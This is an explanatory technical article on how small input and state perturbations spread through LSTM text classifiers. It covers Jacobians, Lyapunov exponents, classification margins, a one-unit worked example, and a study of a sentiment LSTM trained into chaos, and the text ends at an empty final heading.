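# How small input changes spread through LSTM hidden states, and what this has to do with misclassified text

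## What an LSTM text classifier computes and how its sensitivity is measured

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent neural network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Like other recurrent networks, it applies the same equations at every position of a sequence and uses the result from the previous position as part of the input. To classify a text (as a favourable or unfavourable review, say), an LSTM usually processes it word by word, updates a vector called the hidden state at each word, and predicts the class from the last hidden state. A small change early in the text, or in the hidden state itself, can therefore affect the predicted class only through all the later steps, during which it may die out, persist or grow.

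### LSTMs in 2026

LSTMs no longer lead in text classification. Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, compared seven models on IMDb, a collection of 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. RoBERTa, a transformer (a type of network that relates all the words of a text to one another at once), did best, classifying 93.02% of the test reviews correctly. A linear support vector machine, which works from weighted counts of words and short phrases, reached 89.61%, and the LSTM came last with 85.15%. That probably understates what an LSTM can do, since Shanto and colleagues trained theirs for only four epochs (passes over the training data). Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, trained a model with a single LSTM layer on a different split of the same reviews. At the epoch with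 the lowest test loss, it reached 88.34%, which is still below the support vector machine's score.

The gap narrows when a transformer supplies the word vectors. Hasan, Saquer and Zhang (2025), in *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media*, sorted Reddit posts into six mental-health conditions and a control group. Their best LSTM took its word vectors from the transformer BERT and predicted from a weighted sum of all its hidden states (attention). Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 88% to 98% across the classes, compared with 91% to 99% for RoBERTa, and it trained in about one hour, compared with RoBERTa's four. Without attention, the same LSTM scored between 25% and 67%. The learning rate may partly explain these low scores, because Hasan and colleagues chose one millionth for every model, which is very low for an LSTM that starts from random weights.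 Their count of arithmetic operations also makes the LSTM look more efficient than it is. They report 9.5 million operations for the combined model and 179 billion for BERT alone, so they evidently left out the BERT run that produces the word vectors.

Small classifiers are still useful despite large language models. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found that BERT-family transformers fine-tuned on the task matched and often beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and latency. The study did not test an LSTM, but its results suggest that the practical alternative to one is a small transformer.

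Researchers still study what happens inside LSTMs, though LSTMs are no longer the most accurate models. Jalan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir as a Dynamical System*, treat the LSTM as an iterated map, the kind of object for which mathematicians developed the theory of stability and chaos. They consider recurrent networks the most natural neural networks for this theory because the iteration is explicit. The networks are also small enough to run many thousands of times. Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs with 8 to 128 hidden dimensions, 28 times for each size, and looked for "avalanches", unbroken runs of steps in which at least one dimension is far from its average. In the smallest networks, each active dimension led to about 0.9 active dimensions at the next step, close to 1, the value at which activity neither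 dies out nor explodes. In larger networks, this number was further below 1.

Researchers now apply the same theory to large language models. *Chaos in reason* (2026) concludes that a single hidden-state vector does not adequately capture the effective state of such a model. An LSTM is an easier case because its whole state is two vectors. State-space models, a newer family of sequence models, also use recurrence.

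### From words to a label

Take the four-word review "not a good film". A lookup table first turns each word into its embedding, a vector of numbers that training usually adjusts along with the rest of the network. Ren and Feng use 8 numbers per word, Wei and colleagues 32. Write $x_1, \dots, x_4$ for the four embeddings, $h_t$ for the hidden state after word $t$, and $c_t$ for the cell state, the LSTM's internal memory. Both states start as zero vectors. At each word the LSTM computes

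$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{(forget gate)}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{(input gate)}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{(output gate)}\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{(candidate value)}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t && \text{(cell state)}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{(hidden state)}
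\end{aligned}
$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ are learned in training and are the same at every step. In the network of Wei and colleagues, which has 32 numbers per embedding and 60 hidden dimensions, they contain 22,320 numbers.

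The fifth line is the core of the design. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state, so a gate entry near 1 preserves the corresponding cell entry and one near 0 erases it. The input gate sets how much of the new content, the candidate value, enters the cell state. The output gate then sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state.

At the word "not" there is no memory yet, and the cell state becomes simply $i_1 \odot \tilde c_1$. When "good" arrives, $h_2$ already depends on "not a", and $h_2$ enters all three gates and the candidate value. The same word can therefore change the memory in a different way than it would in "a very good film". After the last word the readout turns $h_4$ into a score. With two classes, a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ are enough:

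$$z = w \cdot h_T + b, \qquad p(\text{positive}) = \sigma(z),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. The label is "positive" if $z$ is above zero, which means a probability above one half, and "negative" if it is below. For more classes, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, compute one score $q_m$ per class from the last hidden state and convert the scores into probabilities by dividing each $e^{q_m}$ by the sum of them all.

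Every entry of $h_t$ lies between −1 and 1, but an entry of the memory $c_t$ can grow by up to 1 at each step. Once it is large, $\tanh$ is nearly flat, so a change can remain in the memory but may hardly show in the hidden state. Wei and colleagues, like Ren and Feng, bring every review to 500 tokens (words or other units of text) by cutting long ones and padding short ones with filler. If the filler follows the text, the LSTM has to carry information from a four-word review through 496 more steps before the readout.

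### Noise, replaced words and disturbed states

A perturbation is a small change that an experimenter makes to see its effect. It can be applied at several places in an LSTM classifier. For example, adding noise to an embedding replaces $x_t$ with $x_t + r_t$, where $r_t$ is a vector with a small norm. The experimenter can adjust this norm, but the resulting vector usually doesn't correspond to any word.

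Replacing a word changes its embedding from $x_t$ to another word's embedding $v$, so the perturbation is $r_t = v - x_t$. The vocabulary fixes the length of this perturbation, which may be large. Sato and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of change by allowing only perturbations that combine directions from the present word to other words, in practice its nearest neighbours among the embeddings. A reader can then interpret the perturbation as a substitution. However, the network may respond differently to a short step towards another word than to the full replacement.

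Adding noise to a state changes $h_t$ or $c_t$ directly, without changing the text. Wei and colleagues add random noise to the hidden state, but not the cell state, after the last of the 500 tokens, and then run the LSTM for about 1,100 more steps on zero vectors. Jalan and colleagues point out that the full state of an LSTM is the pair $(h_t, c_t)$, and that treating $h_t$ as the main variable is a common simplification.

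For embeddings and states alike, it makes a great difference how the experimenter picks the direction. A random perturbation comes from a probability distribution, typically a Gaussian. A worst-case perturbation is the most harmful one of a given size. In the notation of Sato and colleagues, it is the solution of

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{\|r\| \le \epsilon} \; \ell(X + r,\, Y),$$

where $X$ stands for all the embeddings of the text, $Y$ for its correct label, $\epsilon$ for the size limit, and the loss $\ell$ for the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $Y$. An exact solution is out of reach for most networks. The usual shortcut treats the loss as linear near $X$ and takes $r = \epsilon\, g / \|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. This costs a single gradient calculation, but it yields only an approximation to the worst case.

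The two kinds of test can give very different results for the same network, so a classifier that withstands random noise on its embeddings may still be easy to fool. In $n$ dimensions, a random direction typically has about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along the gradient. A review of 500 tokens with 32 numbers each has 16,000 dimensions, so random noise typically shifts the loss, to first order, by about 1/126 as much as a change of the same length along the gradient. For noise on a hidden state of 60 dimensions, the fraction is about one eighth.

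### Measures of growth and decay

The basic tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of one state with respect to the one before. If $s_t = (h_t, c_t)$ is the full state, then

$$J_t = \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}, \qquad \delta s_t \approx J_t\, \delta s_{t-1}.$$

Each entry measures how strongly one number in the new state responds to a small change in one number of the old state. For an LSTM, the entries follow from the six equations above by the chain rule. Over many steps the matrices multiply, so a small perturbation $\delta s_0$ at step 0 becomes $\delta s_T \approx J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1\, \delta s_0$ at step $T$. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, stress that the same products, transposed, carry error signals backwards during training. Exploding gradients, a well-known obstacle in training recurrent networks, therefore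 have the same source as exploding perturbations.

The gain is the factor by which a change has grown or shrunk at the place where one measures it:

$$G_T = \frac{\|\delta s_T\|}{\|\delta s_0\|}.$$

The formula gives the gain for a single hidden dimension when the numerator is the change in that dimension, and the gain for the output when the numerator is the change in the score $z$. Changes in size compound over steps, so a perturbation that grows by 5% per step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps, and one that shrinks by 5% per step has lost more than 99% of its size.

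The finite-time Lyapunov exponent expresses the gain as a rate:

$$\lambda_T = \frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{\|\delta s_T\|}{\|\delta s_0\|} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \frac{\|\delta s_t\|}{\|\delta s_{t-1}\|}.$$

The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithmic growth per step of the difference between two nearby states. It is positive if the difference has grown and negative if it has shrunk. For growth of 5% per step, it is 0.049. The exponent is useful mainly while the two states stay close together, because hidden states cannot drift apart without limit. With 60 dimensions between −1 and 1, their distance never exceeds 15.5. Programs therefore either use the Jacobians to follow an infinitesimal difference, or shrink a finite difference back to its starting size at regular intervals and add up the logarithms of its growth. Vogt and colleagues follow a set of perturbations at right angles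 to each other, which gives one exponent for each direction. On their two tasks, this took about 4% of the training time.

An exponent is measured over a particular stretch of a particular run. Jalan and colleagues describe how exponents vary over short stretches and how they vary less as the stretches lengthen. The average can also be negative even when there is a burst of growth partway through. Most important for text, the exponent depends on the input. Vogt and colleagues compute it while the network processes a sequence, whereas Wei and colleagues first remove the input to isolate the network's own behaviour. Vogt and colleagues note that strong input tends to stabilise recurrent networks. A network that is chaotic on zero vectors may therefore be stable on an actual review.

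The Jacobian and the exponent describe the neighbourhood of one sequence of states. The Lipschitz constant covers all states at once. For one step $s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t)$ it is

$$L = \sup_{s \neq s'} \frac{\|F(s, x_t) - F(s', x_t)\|}{\|s - s'\|},$$

the largest factor by which a single step can increase the distance between any two states that receive the same input. If $L$ is below 1 for every input, all differences fade. If $L$ is above 1, growth is possible but need not occur, and the guarantee over many steps soon becomes useless: a factor of 1.2 per step permits, over 500 steps, a gain with forty digits.

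### When the label changes

None of these measures involves the label. For that one needs the margin, the difference between the score of the predicted class and that of its nearest rival:

$$m = q_{\text{predicted}} - \max_{k \neq \text{predicted}} q_k.$$

A two-class model with the single score $z$ behaves as if the rival's score were always zero. Its margin is the absolute value $|z|$, and the sign of $z$ gives the label. If a perturbation changes the last hidden state by $\delta h_T$, the new score is $z + w \cdot \delta h_T$. The label changes exactly when

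$$|w \cdot \delta h_T| > |z| \quad \text{and} \quad w \cdot \delta h_T \text{ has the opposite sign to } z.$$

With a linear readout, this condition is valid for changes of any size. If we compute $\delta h_T$ from the product of Jacobians, the condition is only a first-order approximation and is reliable only for small perturbations, but many word replacements cause large ones.

A two-dimensional hidden state shows how much the direction of a change matters. Let $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$ and $h_T = (0.5, 0.2)$, so that $z = 0.8$ and the label is "positive". A change of $(-0.3, 0.3)$ lowers the score by 0.9 to −0.1, and the label becomes "negative". A change of $(0.3, 0.6)$ is about 60% longer but leaves the score at 0.8, because its two contributions cancel. The shortest change that brings the score to zero points opposite to $w$ and has length $|z| / \|w\|$, here 0.36. A high gain is therefore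 harmless if the change grows only in directions that don't affect the score. If a text's margin is narrow, even a low gain can change its label.

The condition does not depend on the text's correct label. A perturbation that satisfies it makes a correct prediction wrong or, in a two-class model, a wrong prediction correct. A review with a wide margin and a very stable hidden state can still be misclassified, for instance because the model learned the wrong weight for a sarcastic phrase.

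## A small change followed step by step through an LSTM cell

Suppose an LSTM has read "not a", and someone slightly changes its cell state and hidden state before it reads "good". Differentiating the six cell equations gives the approximate size of the change after it reads "good".

### The Jacobian of one step

Write $\delta c_{t-1}$ and $\delta h_{t-1}$ for the two alterations and leave the word $x_t$ as it is. The gates and the candidate value depend on the previous hidden state but not on the previous cell state, so only $\delta h_{t-1}$ changes them. The sigmoid has the slope $\sigma(a)(1-\sigma(a))$ and $\tanh$ has the slope $1-\tanh^2(a)$. To first order, therefore,

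$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta f_t &= f_t \odot (1-f_t) \odot U_f\,\delta h_{t-1}, & \delta i_t &= i_t \odot (1-i_t) \odot U_i\,\delta h_{t-1},\\
\delta o_t &= o_t \odot (1-o_t) \odot U_o\,\delta h_{t-1}, & \delta \tilde c_t &= (1-\tilde c_t^{\,2}) \odot U_c\,\delta h_{t-1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The product rule, applied to $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t$, gives four terms:

$$\delta c_t = f_t \odot \delta c_{t-1} + c_{t-1} \odot \delta f_t + \tilde c_t \odot \delta i_t + i_t \odot \delta \tilde c_t .$$

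The first term is the change that was already in the memory, scaled by the forget gate. The other three all come from the hidden state, which affects how much old memory the cell keeps, how much new content it admits and what that content is. They combine into one matrix,

$$K_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1} \odot f_t \odot (1-f_t)\big)U_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(\tilde c_t \odot i_t \odot (1-i_t)\big)U_i + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_t \odot (1-\tilde c_t^{\,2})\big)U_c ,$$

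where $\mathrm{diag}$ places a vector on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix. With $F_t = \mathrm{diag}(f_t)$, the change in the memory is $\delta c_t = F_t\,\delta c_{t-1} + K_t\,\delta h_{t-1}$.

The new hidden state $o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$ changes for two reasons, the altered memory and the altered output gate:

$$\delta h_t = D_t\,\delta c_t + R_t\,\delta h_{t-1}, \quad D_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_t)\big), \quad R_t = \mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh(c_t) \odot o_t \odot (1-o_t)\big)U_o .$$

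Substituting $\delta c_t$ completes the Jacobian. With the cell state written first (the order affects no gain), it is

$$
\begin{pmatrix} \delta c_t \\ \delta h_t \end{pmatrix} =
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} F_t & K_t \\ D_tF_t & D_tK_t + R_t \end{pmatrix}}_{J_t}
\begin{pmatrix} \delta c_{t-1} \\ \delta h_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}.
$$

A network with 60 hidden dimensions has a 120 × 120 Jacobian, which changes with each word because the gates and states change.

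Some published versions of this matrix contain errors. Özalp, Margazoglou and Magri (2023), who trained LSTMs to forecast chaotic physical systems, derived the same four blocks, but their printed formula uses the new cell state instead of the old one in the forget-gate term and omits the output gate's weight matrix. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026) reprint it unchanged in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*. The cell-state error is easy to see at the first word of a text. Since $c_0$ is zero, a change in the forget gate has no effect there, yet the printed formula gives one whenever $c_1$ is not zero. The errors probably did not affect the 2023 calculations, because the largest Lyapunov exponents that Özalp and colleagues obtained from their two LSTMs for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation were only 3.7% and 0.2% off the reference value.

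### The direct path and the path through the hidden state

The Jacobian is the sum of two matrices, one for each part of the old state:

$$J_t = A_t + B_t, \qquad A_t = \begin{pmatrix} F_t & 0 \\ D_tF_t & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B_t = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & K_t \\ 0 & D_tK_t + R_t \end{pmatrix}.$$

*h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) uses this split to analyse training. $A_t$ describes the direct path, where a change stays in the memory and the forget gate scales it. $B_t$ describes the path through the hidden state, where a change alters the gates and the candidate value before returning to the memory.

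On the direct path alone, each step multiplies a change by its forget gate. With a gate of 0.95 at every step, a change shrinks to 0.36 of its size over 20 steps. A gate of 0.99 leaves 0.82, and a gate of 0.5 leaves about one millionth. In the padded reviews of the previous section, 496 steps of filler follow a four-word text, so even a gate of 0.99 at every filler step leaves only 0.7% of a change to the text.

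Because a forget gate is always below 1, the direct path cannot enlarge a change. A change can grow only along the path through the hidden state. As Kanuparthi and colleagues point out, the entries of $A_t$ stay bounded over a finite text, whereas those of $B_t$ are linear in the recurrent weights, so large weights can make them large. Multiplying out $(A_T + B_T)\cdots(A_1 + B_1)$ gives one product for each route through the network. Over 20 steps there are more than a million routes, and those that pass through the hidden state many times contain high powers of the weights.

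### Adding up the effects of the words

If the words change as well, each step adds a new contribution. For a change $r_t$ in the embedding of word $t$,

$$\delta s_t \approx J_t\,\delta s_{t-1} + E_t\,r_t, \qquad E_t = \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

The matrix $E_t$ needs no new derivation. A word enters the gates and the candidate value in the same way as the previous hidden state does, so $E_t$ is the right-hand column of $J_t$ with the input weights $W$ in place of the recurrent weights $U$. Starting from an unaltered initial state and applying the formula at every step gives

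$$\delta h_T \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \end{pmatrix} J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{t+1}\,E_t\,r_t ,$$

where the block $(0\;\,I)$ selects the hidden state from the pair. In "not a good film", a change to "film" contributes $E_4 r_4$ and passes through no Jacobian. A change to "good" contributes $J_4E_3r_3$, and one to "not" contributes $J_4J_3J_2E_1r_1$. The later words thus affect the result even if nobody touches them, because they determine the Jacobians through which an earlier change has to pass. Filler after the text does so too.

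The readout turns the sum into a change in the score,

$$\delta z = w \cdot \delta h_T \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \cdot r_t ,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding of word $t$. The terms have signs, so changes to two words can cancel or reinforce each other. Random noise therefore cancels to a large extent, whereas in a worst-case perturbation all terms push the score the same way.

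### A cell with one unit

A cell with a single unit is small enough to calculate by hand. In this example, the forget and output gates are both 0.9 and the input gate is 0.8. The candidate value is 0, and its recurrent weight is 0.5. The other recurrent weights are 0, so the gates do not depend on the hidden state, and the matrix $K_t$ is the single number $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$.

Take first a cell state of 0, where $\tanh$ has slope 1. Suppose a slightly different word has raised the cell state by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The hidden state has then risen by $0.9\varepsilon$, since the output gate is 0.9. At the next step the forget gate keeps $0.9\varepsilon$ of the change in the memory. Meanwhile the change in the hidden state raises the candidate value by $0.5 \times 0.9\varepsilon = 0.45\varepsilon$, of which the input gate admits $0.36\varepsilon$. Altogether the cell state has changed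 by

$$(0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4)\,\varepsilon = 1.26\,\varepsilon .$$

Ten such steps enlarge the change about ten times.

When the cell state is 2, the cell is saturated. Here $\tanh$ is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.07, so the hidden state changes by only $0.064\varepsilon$. The path through the candidate value feeds back $0.025\varepsilon$ instead of $0.36\varepsilon$. The change is multiplied by about 0.925 at each step, so 0.46 of it remains after ten steps.

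| Cell state | Slope of tanh | Factor per step | Size of the change after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.925 | 0.46 |

The three rows have the same weights and gates but different cell states. In a classifier, the cell state depends on the text so far, so the same unit can amplify a change after one opening sentence and damp it after another. In this cell, changes grow while the cell state is between about −1.25 and 1.25, and they fade outside that range.

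The table holds the states fixed for illustration. A cell state of 0 with a candidate value of 0 does stay at 0, but a cell state of 2 would fall to 1.8 at the next step, because the forget gate removes a tenth of it and nothing replaces the loss. To stay at 2, the cell would need a candidate value of 0.25, which lowers the factor slightly, to 0.924. In a real text the gates change too, and each step has its own factor.

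The effect of a perturbation also depends on where it enters. Suppose we add noise to the hidden state but not to the cell state, as Wei and colleagues did. With the cell at state 0, the first step carries 0.4 of the noise into the memory, and this change grows by a factor of 1.26 at each later step. After ten steps in total, the change in the memory is 3.2 times the original noise. The same noise added only to the cell state would have grown to 7.2 times its size, since 0.9 of it survives the first step.

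Leaving the cell state out of the Jacobian is more serious. Vogt and colleagues print the forget-gate term with the correct index, but they differentiate $h_t$ with respect to $h_{t-1}$ alone and treat $c_{t-1}$ as a constant, which omits the direct path entirely. For the one-unit cell at state 0, this leaves a factor of 0.36 per step, so over ten steps a change appears to shrink to less than one twenty-thousandth of its size, when it actually grows tenfold. They acknowledge that an LSTM has further degrees of freedom, which would double the number of exponents. The example suggests that an exponent calculated without them can even have the wrong sign.

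Gates saturate as well. The slope of the forget gate, $f(1-f)$, is 0.25 at a value of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99, so a gate that is almost fully open or closed hardly reacts to small changes. In $K_t$ this slope is multiplied by $c_{t-1}$, so the same small change in the gate has a greater effect on a larger memory. With a cell state of 5, a forget gate of 0.9 and a recurrent weight of 1 from another unit, a change of 0.1 in that unit's output moves the memory by 0.045 through the forget gate. With a cell state of 0, it has no effect through that gate. Saturation therefore damps the changes a unit feeds back to itself, but other units can still disturb it, and this coupling can also make changes grow.

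### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Researchers first studied these products because they made recurrent networks hard to train. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed why gradient descent has trouble learning that an early input matters for a late output. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, traces this difficulty to the product of Jacobians. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a sum over steps, and the term for an early step contains a long product. If the product shrinks, the gradient vanishes and the network cannot learn from early words, while a growing product makes the gradient explode, so that a single update can undo earlier learning.

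The same factors determine how well a network stores information. For a network to hold an early fact reliably, small disturbances to the stored value must die out, but then the gradients shrink too. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi found that vanishing gradients are especially severe in this case. A classifier whose hidden state is very robust to changes in the opening words may therefore have been hard to train on those words.

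*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) extends the analysis from a single unit to whole weight matrices. It studies a recurrent network without gates, whose Jacobian at each step is the recurrent weight matrix times the slopes of the activation function, which are at most 1 for $\tanh$ and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Gradients must vanish if the largest singular value of the weight matrix is below 1 for $\tanh$ or below 4 for the sigmoid, and they can explode only if it is above that threshold. The paper states the condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue, but its proof bounds the norm of the matrix, which equals the largest singular value and can exceed the largest eigenvalue.

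An LSTM has no threshold on a single weight matrix that guarantees small changes will fade. In a plain $\tanh$ unit, a recurrent weight of 0.5 is enough to guarantee this. The one-unit LSTM cell has the same recurrent weight but amplifies changes by 26% per step, because feedback through the hidden state adds to the 0.9 of the change that the forget gate preserves. The direct path through the cell state protects an LSTM from vanishing gradients, but it also brings the factor by which a change is multiplied at each step close enough to 1 that weak feedback can push it above 1.

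Pascanu and colleagues proposed clipping to deal with exploding gradients. Clipping scales the gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a threshold. This limits how far the weights move in one update but doesn't change the forward equations, so a network trained with clipping can still amplify small input changes.

Kanuparthi and colleagues argue that when an LSTM's weights are large, gradients through the hidden state swamp those on the direct path, which carry the long-range information. Their method, h-detach, randomly blocks the gradient through the hidden state during training. They tested it on a task in which an LSTM has to reproduce its first few inputs after a long delay. With a delay of 300 steps, ordinary training reached about 82% accuracy at best, and h-detach reached 100%. When they trained networks on a delay of 100 steps and tested them on 200, the ordinary LSTM scored 65%,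 and one trained with the gradient blocked a quarter of the time scored 91%. These results support the claim that the direct path carries long-range information. They do not show that the resulting networks are more stable, because h-detach leaves both paths open when the network runs forward, and Kanuparthi and colleagues did not measure how perturbations spread.

Livi (2025), in *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, estimates how much more training data a network needs to learn a dependency as the product fades. For each distance between an input and its effect, he adds up how strongly the gradient still reaches the units. The number of training sequences needed to detect a dependency grows as the inverse square of this total if the gradient noise is Gaussian, and faster if the noise has occasional very large values. Suppose the total shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per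 step, matching a forget gate of 0.95, and so falls to 0.36 of its initial value after 20 steps. With Gaussian noise, detecting a dependency at that distance would take about eight times as much data as at distance zero. According to Livi, learning can fail for lack of data even where the Jacobian products are numerically stable.

To make such estimates tractable, Livi replaces the full product with a leading term and a first correction. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the products of gates capture the main attenuation in some regimes, but that in others the neglected terms accumulate and change the result significantly. In the one-unit cell, keeping only the direct path and the routes with a single detour through the hidden state gives $0.9^{10} + 10 \times 0.9^9 \times d$ after ten steps, where $d$ is the contribution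 of one detour. At a cell state of 2, where changes fade, the result is 0.45, close to the full value of 0.46. At a cell state of 0, where changes grow, it is 1.7 instead of 10.1.

### Where the linear approximation fails

Even the complete product of Jacobians is exact only for infinitesimal changes. To see how long it remains accurate, let the one-unit cell run freely, with no contribution from the input or the bias to its candidate value. Start one copy with a cell state of 0.01 and another with −0.01, each with the matching hidden state. Multiplying the initial difference of 0.02 by 1.26 at each step gives the linear prediction, which we can compare with the actual states:

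| Steps | Difference predicted with the factor 1.26 | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.201 |
| 20 | 2.03 | 1.74 |
| 30 | 20.5 | 4.65 |

The prediction is nearly perfect for the first ten steps but no longer useful by the thirtieth. As the copies move away from zero, $\tanh$ flattens and growth slows. One copy eventually settles at 3.37 and the other at −3.37. If they had started at 0.01 and 0.03, the initial difference would have been the same, but both would have been on the same side of zero. The difference would have risen to about 0.77 after 20 steps, fallen to 0.40 after 30 and then disappeared as both copies settled at 3.37.

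Pascanu and colleagues describe this behaviour in terms of basins of attraction, the sets of starting states that lead to the same final state. In the one-unit cell, the boundary between the two basins is at zero. A tiny change that moves the state across this boundary grows into a large difference, while a change of the same size within one basin eventually fades. If the score has the same sign as the hidden state, the pair of copies separated by the boundary receives opposite labels, and the pair within one basin receives the same label. In a text, each new word can push the state back across the boundary, so the starting state determines the final state less than it does in a cell that runs without input.

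The exponential phase ends in the same way in larger systems. Magri and colleagues ran the Lorenz system, a simplified three-equation model of atmospheric convection, from two starting points $10^{-9}$ apart. The separation grew exponentially until about time 25 and then levelled off. The exponential phase was long because the initial difference was so small. A replaced word can change an LSTM's state so much at once that there is no exponential phase to measure, even if long training has made the LSTM chaotic.

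The linear approximation can also underestimate a change. In the saturated cell from before, the cell state is 2 and the hidden state is 0.87. If a replacement word closes the forget gate and writes −0.5 into the memory, the cell state falls by 2.5. Using the slope at 2, the linear approximation predicts that the hidden state falls by 0.16, to 0.71. It actually falls by 1.28, to −0.42, because the new cell state lies far outside the flat part of the curve. If the readout takes the sign of the hidden state, the label changes, though the linear approximation predicts that it stays the same. For whole-word replacements, running the network on both texts and subtracting the hidden states is therefore safer. This gives the exact change at every step, and the Jacobians can then help explain at which words it grew.

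## A sentiment LSTM trained into chaos

Without input, the one-unit cell of the previous section settles into one of two resting states. Wei and colleagues ran a whole sentiment classifier without input after every epoch of a very long training run, and compared its long-run behaviour with its loss on unseen reviews. During training, the network moved back and forth between an ordered phase, in which nearby states converge, and a chaotic phase, in which they move apart and stay apart. The loss on unseen reviews was lowest when the network first passed from order to chaos.

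### Noise after the last word

Wei and colleagues used 35,000 of the IMDb reviews for training and 15,000 for testing. They trained their network, which had 60 hidden dimensions, for 1,000 epochs using the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and no regularisation to limit the weights. They overfitted the network deliberately, continuing after the test loss began to rise, when most practitioners would have stopped. They report that they froze the embedding and output layers during training, so any change in the network's behaviour from one epoch to the next comes from the LSTM's own weights.

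After each epoch, they applied the noise test described earlier to the same 500 test reviews. Once the LSTM had read a review, they ran two copies of the network, one with Gaussian noise in its hidden state, on zero vectors up to step 1,599. From these runs they calculated an average distance, a bifurcation map and a Lyapunov exponent.

The average distance is

$$\tilde D = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} \ln\!\big(\,\|h'_i - h_i\| + e^{-15}\big),$$

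where $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the final hidden states of the two copies for review $i$. The constant $e^{-15}$, about 0.0000003, keeps the logarithm finite when the copies have merged to within rounding error. A value of −15 therefore means that the noise has died out after practically every review. At the other end, the greatest possible distance of 15.5 limits $\tilde D$ to about 2.7. Values in between are ambiguous. The average is −7.5 if the copies end up 0.00055 apart after all 500 reviews, but also if they merge after half of the reviews and end up a distance of 1 apart after the other half.

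The bifurcation map uses only the final states, not the distance between copies. For each review, Wei and colleagues add up the 60 entries of the final hidden state, subtract the average over all reviews, and plot the 500 results above the epoch number. They checked that when the sums are identical, the full vectors are too. If all the points coincide, every review has therefore led to the same final state, which carries no information about the review. Two points may represent two resting states, or a single cycle between two states that different reviews entered at different times. A wide scatter suggests chaos but doesn't prove it, since a network with hundreds of resting states would also produce one. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (2019) already contained bifurcation diagrams of trained LSTMs, including an LSTM that classified sequences of 100 symbols, but Wei and colleagues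 plot the map for the whole of training.

Wei and colleagues calculated the finite-time Lyapunov exponent over 1,000 steps from a starting difference of $10^{-7}$. Unlike the distance, the exponent doesn't saturate. At a growth rate of 0.05 per step, such a difference reaches a size of 1 after about 320 steps, and at 0.1 per step after about 160. By step 1,100 the distances in the two networks look alike, although one growth rate is twice the other. The transitions stayed at the same epochs when they varied the starting difference between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$ and the number of steps between 200 and 2,000.

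### From epoch 1 to epoch 1,000

Until about epoch 50, nearly all reviews lead to the same final state. Between epochs 50 and 100, there are two final states. Chaos begins at epoch 114, which also has the lowest test loss of the run and the 88.34% accuracy mentioned earlier. For the next 380 epochs the network is mostly chaotic, with ordered intervals so short that the accompanying dips in the loss look like noise.

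From about epoch 500, the test loss repeatedly climbs for many epochs and then falls sharply within a single one. Wei and colleagues count eight such cycles before epoch 1,000 and call this "multiple descent". The average distance climbs with the loss and drops with it, for example near epochs 600, 700, 850 and 1,000, and the exponent crosses zero at the drops. The network first enters chaos at epoch 114, the best epoch, whereas the later drops in loss occur when it returns to order.

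A smaller drop in the loss near epoch 650 doesn't fit the pattern, because the distance, the map and the exponent all stay the same. Wei and colleagues found a difference only when they looked at the intermediate states. In the first 300 steps the network behaves differently before and after epoch 650, but it then settles into order in both cases. They call this transient chaos. The network's behaviour over a few hundred steps can change, and the loss with it, while its behaviour after 1,100 steps stays the same.

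### Why the phase might change repeatedly

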